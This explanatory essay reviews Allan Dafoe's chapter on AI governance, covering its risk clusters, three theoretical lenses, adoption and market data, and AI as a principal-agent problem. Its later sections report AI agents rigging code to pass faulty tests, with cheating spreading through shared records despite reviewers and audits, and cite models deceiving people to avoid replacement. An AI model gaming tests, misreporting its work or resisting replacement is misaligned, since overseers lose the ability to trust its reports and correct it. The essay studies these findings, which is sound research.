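# Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses"

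## What is the chapter, and what does it count as AI governance?

*AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses* is the first chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which covers how societies direct the building and use of artificial intelligence. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote it in May 2022 to introduce the field. Dafoe defines AI governance, argues that the field should be broad, and offers three "lenses" on what AI does to a society. Dafoe describes AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity; an information technology, like the printing press; and an intelligence technology, a class in which Dafoe also includes markets, bureaucracies and computers. The last part covers the problems that institutions would have to manage. Dafoe thinks the hardest of these come from rivalry between great powers.

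Dafoe wrote the chapter in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The AMiner index of scholarly papers lists the online version as *AI Governance* (2023), and the printed handbook, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), followed a year later. The chapter is the first in the handbook, and the publisher's page for the Indian edition, Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists forty-nine chapters in nine sections.

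Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he worked there on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for war. In 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The centre later left the university because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role and Oxford would not let him hold both posts, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director, dates the separation to 2021. The contents list of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* gives Dafoe's titles as Head of Long-term Strategy and Governance at DeepMind and President of GovAI. He is now DeepMind's Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

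So a text that defines the field for newcomers came from inside a company that people in the field hope to help govern. Dafoe had worked out many of its arguments at Oxford before the move, and the text's origin does not make them wrong. Still, the companies he uses as cautionary examples include Boeing, Uber, Enron and Facebook, but not Google. He also ranks a problem between states as the hardest, rather than one between AI laboratories and the public.

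### A definition in two halves

Dafoe uses "AI governance" descriptively to mean the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. He also uses it normatively, for the aspiration that these promote good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. He defines AI very broadly, as machines capable of sophisticated information processing, so the definition doesn't limit the field to one technique or product.

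The descriptive half of the definition lets a researcher study a bad arrangement, such as a secret surveillance programme, as AI governance. The normative half gives the field a purpose. However, Dafoe does not rank the five virtues, and they can conflict. For example, an emergency rule that a few officials draft in a week may be safe and effective without being inclusive, and some citizens will doubt its legitimacy. The definition does not resolve these trade-offs, which make up much of the politics of AI.

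Dafoe's definition of governance includes behaviour, norms and institutions from every part of society, not just government. A laboratory that asks colleagues to check a paper for dangerous content before publication is practising governance, even though no official takes part. This breadth matters later in the chapter because no government has authority over the great powers, so treaties, norms and independent organisations have to fill the role that a legislature and its agencies might fill within a country.

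Dafoe's definition of AI governance developed over several years. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, an undated talk from his time at Yale and Oxford, he described only the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. By 2019, in his slides for *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he had separated the descriptive part of the definition from the normative part, which listed four virtues. The chapter adds safety as a fifth. Its main definition also drops "global" and "advanced", so it covers even a local rule on automated parking fines. The chapter is mostly about much larger issues, though, and Dafoe says he emphasizes a second formulation, in which the field studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems.

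Other papers define the subject differently. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, keeps the restriction to advanced systems and organises the subject by the conditions that determine how hard the problem is. Some of these concern deployment, such as where AI researchers work and how the supply chain for key inputs runs. Others concern governance, such as how far people trust developers and what regulation already exists. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, from 2024, Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues cover one part of the field, the technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. They say that earlier overviews focused on socio-political problems, which is true of Dafoe's chapter. His definition allows for the engineering side, but he writes little about it. He discusses verification, for example, mainly as a bargaining problem in which a state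 must show a rival enough to reassure it without exposing its own secrets.

### The risks and the timetable

To show what is at stake, Dafoe sorts the extreme risks into four clusters:

- Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism. A falling share of income for workers and a public divided by AI-filtered communication could weaken the foundations of democracy. Surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule more robust.
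- Great-power war. AI could make a crisis escalate faster than humans can manage, or give states a reason to strike first.
- Control, alignment and political order. Control is the problem of human intention governing what an AI does. Alignment is one aspect of it: building AI agents whose goals are the intentions of their principal, the person or body for whom they act. Dafoe compares both with the old difficulty of keeping armies, corporations and parties answerable, which societies have solved only in patches.
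- Value erosion. In a competition, rivals may sacrifice safety, or anything else they value, because giving it up brings an advantage.

Only the third cluster centres on AI systems that escape human control. The other three could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, so a perfect technical solution to alignment would leave most of the problems on the list unsolved. This is much of Dafoe's case for a broad field. He does not claim that AI is harmful on balance, and he notes that economists overwhelmingly expect benefits large enough, in principle, to make everyone better off.

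To estimate when broadly human-level AI might arrive, Dafoe drew on a survey of machine learning researchers that Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021. The median forecast was an 8% chance within one decade, 22% within two, and more than 50% by 2060. He added that Ajeya Cotra had reached similar forecasts in 2020 by comparing trends in computer hardware with estimates of the brain's computing power.

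Those numbers are now out of date. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. People who run AI laboratories expect a shorter wait. *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile of DeepMind's resident political philosopher in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the company's head, Demis Hassabis, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability) within three to five years. An executive's prediction is a different kind of evidence from a survey, and the questions are worded differently, but both forecasts have moved in the same direction.

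Dafoe places wide deployment in the "coming years" and radical transformation in the "coming decades". His argument does not depend on any particular date, but the sequence he describes does depend on that gap. If radical transformation came within years, institutions would face the ordinary and extreme problems together, without first having time to practise on the ordinary ones.

### Earlier versions of the scheme

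Three years before the chapter, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses the technology unethically, for instance to make deepfakes for a political smear. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a single person who could have acted better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which concerns the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely whoever is in charge. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the snow moving.

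Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of this kind of cause than as proof of it. Their parallel for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, the enemy might feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, and war could follow without the use of any AI weapon.

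The surroundings also shape the technology. In early 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that safety requires changing such pressures as well as the technology.

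The Uber case also shows a weakness in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme. They call a risk structural when changing one agent's behaviour would leave it roughly the same. The crash counts as an accident, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on would probably have saved a life that night, but it also counts as structural, because the next engineer would have faced the same pressures. Real events are hard to sort into the three categories, and an analyst who counts incidents by category will get numbers that depend on how far back along the chain of causes they look. The categories work better as questions to ask about a single event, which is closer to how Zwetsloot and Dafoe use them, since they speak of "perspectives" throughout. The chapter no longer gives the structural idea its own heading. Dafoe uses the term for the pressure that a race puts on safety, and the reasoning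 recurs wherever he writes about competition.

In 2020 Dafoe set out a different trio, of perspectives on what advanced AI will be like. In the superintelligence perspective, the main event is the arrival of one or a few artificial agents far more capable than humans. In the ecology perspective, many varied systems, some more like services or corporations than agents, together outperform people at important tasks. In the general purpose technology perspective, even mundane AI can shift wages, surveillance and military power by spreading through the economy. Dafoe thought that someone who expects a sudden superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, while someone who expects either of the other futures should spread effort across many institutions and disciplines.

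Of these three perspectives, only general purpose technology keeps its name in the 2022 chapter. It was also the oldest. Dafoe already called AI a potent general purpose technology in the opening sentence of *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he first drafted in 2017. The information lens is new. The intelligence lens covers much of what the superintelligence and ecology perspectives did, and includes both single goal-seeking agents and diffuse systems such as markets.

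The larger change is that the 2020 perspectives, though compatible, were based on different expectations about the future, while the 2022 lenses are classes of technology with long histories. Each class is roughly nested in the one before, and all of them apply to AI at once. Readers can use the lenses whether they think superintelligence is a fantasy or expect it next year. The drawback is that the lenses, unlike the earlier perspectives, offer no guidance on how readers should divide their effort according to the future they believe in.

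### Ethics, safety and "scalable governance"

By 2022, two communities were already working on the harms of AI, and they often disagreed in public. Huxiu divides them by their beliefs about AGI. The safety camp thinks AGI is close and fears that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals could be catastrophic. The ethics camp thinks such talk distracts from existing harms, especially algorithmic bias, and wants social and political remedies rather than purely technical ones.

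Dafoe considers framing the two as opponents unhelpful and "often misplaced", because the research and policy work that different risks call for overlap considerably. He points to a precedent in AI safety, where early authors relied on thought experiments about superintelligence and their successors increasingly run experiments on existing systems, hoping the methods will carry over to stronger ones. He wants AI governance to take the same approach, which he calls scalable governance, by working on pressing problems that will also be relevant to later and more extreme ones. He adds that the field should welcome people with different motives, since the insight needed to solve a problem may come from someone else's discipline.

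The proposal is attractive but underdeveloped. Dafoe gives no worked example where he introduces the idea, and no test to tell in advance which solutions will scale. A rule requiring banks to explain refused loans might grow into a general duty to account for automated decisions, or it might equally be useless for a system that its own developers cannot explain.

Critics have also argued that the disagreement is about more than a division of labour. Seth Lazar, who wrote the handbook's chapter on power, and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that technical experts alone should not decide which risks count or whose values a system should follow. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in 2024. They traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and urged developers to build systems with a defined scope that engineers can properly test.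 Someone who holds that view objects to the pursuit of AGI itself, and would still disagree with an AGI laboratory even if both found the same method of auditing models useful.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This favors Dafoe, at least as regards the public. The experiments did not test whether the focus on catastrophe diverts grants, legislators' time and young researchers' careers, which is the complaint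 that matters most to many critics.

The evidence on collaboration is less favourable to Dafoe. Roytburg and Miller, also in 2025, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. These conferences publish little legal or political scholarship, so collaboration between the communities may be more common in AI governance than in these technical fields. Dafoe's claim was also about subject matter, which could overlap even if the two communities seldom write papers together.

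Faster progress may settle one of the two disagreements, because the ethics camp will have less reason to dismiss AGI as speculation once it looks near. The disagreement over who chooses the values would remain even with better forecasts, and some people inside the laboratories raise it too. According to Huxiu, Iason Gabriel, Dafoe's colleague at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that in alignment, deciding who selects the values is harder than getting a machine to follow them, and that no single set of values should be imposed on a society whose members reasonably disagree.

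## What follows from treating AI as a general purpose technology and an information technology?

Dafoe starts with a list of effects that people expect from AI, including faster growth, displaced workers, surveillance and shifts in military power. He then sets the list aside because it doesn't explain why these effects should occur. He wants each theoretical lens to include a mechanism from which a reader can derive the effects, and a class of past technologies that worked the same way, so that the history of the steam engine or the telegraph becomes evidence about AI. He also wants the lenses to be few, general enough to apply across policy areas and concrete enough to yield predictions.

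Dafoe admits that the three classes nest only roughly. Writing transformed whole societies, but a dictionary also handles information and does not transform an economy. Dafoe asks readers to treat his claims about each class as hypotheses. Recent data bear on two of them: that AI will change societies faster than most earlier technologies of its kind, and that it will concentrate markets.

### AI as a general purpose technology

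Dafoe defines a general purpose technology as one that is a valuable input to many processes and enables important complementary inventions. Steam engines, railways, electricity and computers qualify. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) exclude nuclear power because too few sectors can use it. They searched US patents from 1990 to 2019 for AI inventions in four different ways. Only 1.36% of the patents they found appeared in all four sets, but every set had the expected traits to some degree: growth, use across many fields and combination with other technologies. AI seems to be a general purpose technology even though people disagree about what counts as AI.

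Dafoe derives several properties of AI from its status as a general purpose technology, one of which is that it can contribute to economic growth. Economists developed the concept largely to explain rises in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot account for. A general purpose technology makes existing processes cheaper and new ones possible, so AI could in principle leave everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers.

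Some people will lose out, because a technology that disrupts production also disrupts the social relations that depend on it. People can't easily foresee these effects from a technology's early versions. The first printing presses were cumbersome and the first computers were huge and hard to program, so few people could have insured themselves against what followed. Workers gained on balance over the past two centuries, but Dafoe thinks this was arguably because the new economies and armies needed them, and that need may not last.

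People who expect to lose may also resist in advance. Dafoe, citing the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, says the outcomes range from minor regulatory protections to revolutions. Expectations that some countries will rise and others decline can lead to aggression and war.

States care about these technologies because industry and armies both depend on them. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe used electricity as their main case. They argued that its military effects were broad, arrived slowly, and favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. These technologies also make arms control especially difficult because their civilian and military uses are hard to separate, as with the railways that carried both freight and armies in 1914.

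Dafoe writes that each of these implications "will apply to AI", which is stronger than a hypothesis. He also relies on a biased sample of history. Economists usually call a technology "general purpose" after it has transformed an economy, so few technologies in the category were disappointments. Their history is therefore better evidence of what such technologies do than of whether a new one will succeed.

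### Will the change come faster this time?

Dafoe thinks AI will probably transform politics and the economy faster than most earlier general purpose technologies did, given the plausible pace of its development. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), he and Ding wrote that AI's effective diffusion would take decades if it followed the pattern of earlier technologies. The two statements are compatible only if AI breaks that pattern, and the pace of development is the only reason Dafoe gives for thinking it will.

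The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this reason fails. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they separate AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and the adoption of those applications. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better methods change the economy only after people have built products and reorganised their work around them, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

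One of their speed limits is safety. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Another limit is the need to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered games within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

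Organisational limits take the longest to overcome. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the redesign required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

AI has been adopted much faster than that. By May 2026, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 about 10% did. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function,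 which immediately raised the figure, so the two sets of results cannot be read as one continuous series. On the wider question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it reached 40.7% (calculated by Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

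Other sources report much higher figures. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but over a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The census figure is the best guide to the ordinary firm, because McKinsey's figure reflects large firms more heavily and Ramp's reflects its own customers.

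Most of this use is still shallow. Only about a quarter of the individual users in the Stanford data use AI every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period was before today's strongest models were released, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

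Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument from earlier data. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they chose the comparisons that make adoption look slow. It also argues that a slow change can still be different in kind from earlier ones. This is a fair point against the word "normal", but it does not support Dafoe's claim about speed.

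National productivity figures are also inconclusive. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews many studies in which AI helped with particular tasks, including one in which customer support agents resolved 14–15% more issues per hour. It also reports that the economist Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, came to think in early 2026 that AI might be contributing to US productivity growth, which was then 2.8% over one year. But growth fell to 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, even though more firms were using AI.

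Defenders of the fast view can reply that measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern known as the "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a general purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganisation and training, which official statistics do not count as output. This may well be happening with AI, but it also means that weak productivity figures are compatible with both a coming boom and a long wait.

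Dafoe looks right about uptake, but his claim is about political and economic transformation, and that claim remains open. The argument that transformation will take decades assumes that people have to do the slow work of redesigning firms. It would be considerably weaker if AI systems could do that work themselves.

### Diffusion and national power

How quickly a technology spreads may also determine which countries gain from it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general purpose technology most widely through its economy, whereas many accounts of great powers credit the country that invents first and dominates a leading industry. He argues that the United States rose to economic leadership before the First World War partly because it trained many mechanical engineers, who spread machine-based production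 across industries, while Germany led in chemicals.

If Ding is right, building the best model a few months before anyone else matters less than the share of ordinary firms that can use a good one, and governments should worry more about training people and less about being first. In the Stanford data, American firms are ahead of firms in six other countries, but China is not one of the six, so the data provide little evidence about the main rivalry. Ding's cases are also technologies that took decades to spread. If a country gained a decisive military capability from AI within a year or two, it could use it before diffusion had time to matter.

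### AI as an information technology

Dafoe defines an information technology as one that improves how people produce, compress, send, copy, store, control or use information. AI improves all of these. For example, it can turn hours of video of a public square into a short record of who was there, when, and what they did.

Dafoe expects such technologies to concentrate markets, for two reasons. The first is their cost structure. A mapping service costs a huge fixed sum to build but almost nothing to provide to one more user, so the largest company has the lowest average cost. The second is network effects, which make a telephone or social network more valuable to each user as others join. Labour markets can follow the same pattern, with a few star performers, researchers or executives taking most of the rewards.

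The same technologies also push towards equality of consumption. Many people can use the same information at once, and information is hard to keep from others. Learning that something is possible can help a competitor catch up, and an employee can leave with digital files. Free services spread the benefits, and Dafoe thinks they may be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to a person with a smartphone. A billionaire uses largely the same maps, films and social media as someone on a median wage.

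How strongly AI favours large companies depends on the cost of running the model for each query. The average cost per query is this running cost plus the fixed cost divided by the number of queries. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for a model that costs $500 million to build.

| Queries served | Average cost if each query costs $0.01 to run | Average cost if each query costs $0.50 to run |
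|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $5.01 | $5.50 |
| 1 billion | $0.51 | $1.00 |
| 100 billion | $0.015 | $0.505 |

When queries are cheap to serve, a company that serves 100 billion of them has a 34-fold cost advantage per query over one that serves 1 billion, but the advantage is only about twofold when queries are expensive. A very small company that serves 100 million queries is at a large disadvantage in both cases, because the fixed cost makes up most of its costs.

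Dafoe's premise is that the computing needed to invent and train a model often costs orders of magnitude more than deploying "an instance of it". That is plausible for one instance, but a company with millions of customers runs many instances, and its average cost depends on their total cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Ratios from the research firm Sacra work out to 48 cents in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third.

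These sums include more than the cost of serving customers, so they set an upper limit on what Anthropic spends on computing to run its models. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. At that margin, serving customers would have cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue, more than the company's whole computing bill for the quarter. Unless Anthropic has large serving costs besides computing, the margin estimate was too low. Even half that cost would be far above the near-zero cost of serving one more map user. The published totals do not show whether running models costs more than training them, but they make the right-hand column of the table a better guide to AI than Dafoe's premise suggests.

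Expensive queries also make equal consumption less likely. A company can give everyone the same film at almost no cost, but an AI agent that works all day for one person is expensive to run, so a billionaire can buy far more of that work than a median earner can.

### Has the market concentrated?

The market for the most advanced models has a few large companies but no settled winner. OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in all of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's revenue exceeded that in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but that the company still lost ground to OpenAI and others. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', so a lead can slip within months.

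Copying also makes a lead hard to keep. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap with the leaders. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A follower that copies pays less of the fixed cost, which reduces the disadvantage shown in the top row of the table.

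However, short leads also favour companies that already have many customers, because a company that must replace its model every few months has less time to spread the cost of each one over its customers. Dafoe's mechanism therefore works better as an explanation of why so few companies compete at the frontier than as a prediction that one of them will win.

Some of the concentration is further up the supply chain. According to Cape Fear Advisors, nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Companies that can commit such sums in advance may get cheaper computing than smaller rivals. This advantage comes from chips, buildings and electricity, which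 are much harder to copy than information, so Dafoe's information lens explains little of it.

### Identity, privacy and central control

Dafoe is more cautious about politics. Easier communication can create broad identities, as when shared print languages helped people in scattered places to think of themselves as one nation. It can also help people who live far apart to organise around a narrower cause. Dafoe's examples include Protestantism, environmentalism and al-Qaeda. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on who could not communicate before and what they want.

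Garfinkel suggested in 2020 that information technology may weaken people's privacy from the authorities while strengthening their privacy from neighbours. Whether someone has more privacy overall depends on whom they want to keep information from. For example, someone who looks up an embarrassing illness online no longer has to ask the village doctor, but leaves a record that a government might obtain.

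Central control depends on how well a ruler can watch and instruct subordinates. The telegraph and radio sharply reduced the independence of ambassadors and ships' captains, who had once acted for weeks without orders. Autonomous weapons could increase central control further by letting a commander use force without officers who might refuse to shoot civilians. The printing press and modern encryption had the opposite effect because they helped people communicate outside the control of those in power.

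Dafoe concludes that it is too early to say whether AI will strengthen the state, weaken it or transform it, which falls short of the rich predictions he wanted from a lens. Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly doubtful about forecasting social effects from a technology alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users, surprised most observers. The information lens is more useful for finding relationships AI might upset, such as those between citizens and police or commanders and officers, than for predicting which side will gain.

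## What changes when AI is seen as an intelligence technology that can replace human work?

Dafoe's third lens treats AI as an intelligence technology, which he defines as an innovation in the ability of some entity, such as a person, firm or state, to solve cognitive tasks. Many people would not call this class of innovations technology. He thinks this lens is the least developed of the three in the literature but arguably shows the most important effects of AI.

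Dafoe arranges intelligence technologies along a range. At one end are tools such as an abacus, a dictionary or a notepad, which do one narrow job and have no effect until somebody uses them. In between are systems such as the price mechanism, peer review and the law, which are more general and work without anyone directing the whole. At the other end are agents such as a monarch's chief adviser, a general staff or a corporation, which behave more like coherent goal-seekers. AI products fall along this whole range. A spelling checker is a tool, while a program that works on a company's software for a day without supervision is close to an agent.

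Dafoe argues that states and firms often need such innovations to survive, and that the modern state arose partly from them. A society therefore cannot easily give up the ones it has trouble controlling.

### An old problem of control

Even simple tools bias decisions towards whatever they measure. Dafoe suggests that governments pay too much attention to gross domestic product, and that social media companies pursued "engagement" at the expense of other things. Larger systems can also fail their users. For example, a market allocates resources badly when it has large externalities, which are side effects on others that buyers and sellers have no incentive to consider.

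Agents can pursue their own goals. The energy company Enron misrepresented its finances with the help of Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check them. President Kennedy struggled with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that they wanted to attack Cuba, so he could overrule them, but Enron's investors did not know they were being misled. Similarly, an AI system that conceals what it has done is a much bigger problem than one that objects to an instruction.

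Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar comparison a few months before the chapter. His *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) treats all three as inventions that reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and then look for patterns. Engineers usually test a machine once and then accept it, but Danzig thinks AI should be treated more like a junior official, who goes through training and probation and then faces regular audits that can lead to promotion or removal. He also warns that societies took centuries to develop their controls on markets and bureaucracies and will have much less time with AI. Anthropic raised the same concern in August 2026, writing that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

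Danzig's comparison suits AI whose work a supervisor can understand. He largely set aside hypothetical superintelligence, which worries Dafoe most because it would be harder to supervise, just as a king has more trouble supervising a brilliant chief adviser than a junior clerk.

### When the agent knows more than the principal

Dafoe treats alignment and control as a form of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the standard remedy, tying pay to results, with the example of a gold mine. The employer cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold and a one-third chance of finding $500 worth, and slacking reverses the odds.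 If the wage is fixed, the miner slacks, and the employer can expect $1,000. If the employer offers a $100 bonus for the larger find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33, which is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The employer's expected profit then rises to about $1,433.

A miner's bonus for finding gold works only because the employer can recognise gold. If the miner could paint rocks well enough to fool everyone, the bonus would reward painting rocks instead of finding gold. Dafoe thinks an AI agent may be able to fool its principal in a similar way, because it may be far more intelligent as well as better informed. The principal may not know what to ask or where to look, or may lack the concepts to understand the answer.

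Dafoe's list of remedies from politics and business includes oversight, transparency, whistleblowers and representation. Audits and performance pay depend on someone being able to judge the work. Other precautions require less understanding. A bank can require two managers to sign off on a large payment even if neither understands the trade behind it, and a company can restrict which files an AI agent may open, although this also makes the agent less useful. Whistleblowing relies on a colleague who understands the work to judge it, and helps only if that colleague is honest. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

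Economists disagree about how much their principal-agent models can contribute. Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of AI agents seizing control do not fit the large literature on agency failures. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that the models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, so they cannot settle the question. In the models, agents can extract more from a principal when they are harder to monitor, though competition between agents may limit how much.

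### An experiment on cheating

A miner slacks because he finds effort unpleasant, but it is less clear what an AI agent gains by failing its principal. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which language models deceived people to achieve goals such as avoiding replacement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations.

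Agents can also fail their principals without any sign of a hidden agenda. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told them not to rig their code to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid (2026) reports in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could read a shared record of their teammates' work in which an automatic check had accepted a cheat.

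Vaid also tried several of the remedies that organisations use on people:

- **Oversight.** An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.
- **Audit.** A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Whistleblowing.** An honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat. Afterwards 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had.

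The reviewer recognised almost every cheat, so the problem was not that the agents were more intelligent than the reviewer. The shared record would count as transparency in a human organisation, but here cheating spread through it. The results also weaken the hope that competition between agents will keep them honest, since agents that read one another's work may all fail in the same way.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training may therefore prevent the problem. The experiments also show that people can run thousands of copies of an AI agent through slightly different situations and compare the results, an advantage they don't have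 over human agents.

### Agents or social technologies?

Some social scientists think that comparing AI models to agents is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model, like print, markets and bureaucracies, is a means for people to use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. A price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model compresses a vast body of text, losing detail. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents may be possible one day, but don't think that making large models bigger will produce them.

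Farrell and colleagues in effect group large models with systems such as markets and bureaucracies, and deny that the models are agents. This is closer to Dafoe's position than it sounds, because he also puts markets and bureaucracies in the same class as AI. If Farrell and colleagues are right, governing AI should resemble regulating a market, with attention to who gains, who loses and which side effects are overlooked. The loyalty of the AI itself would matter much less.

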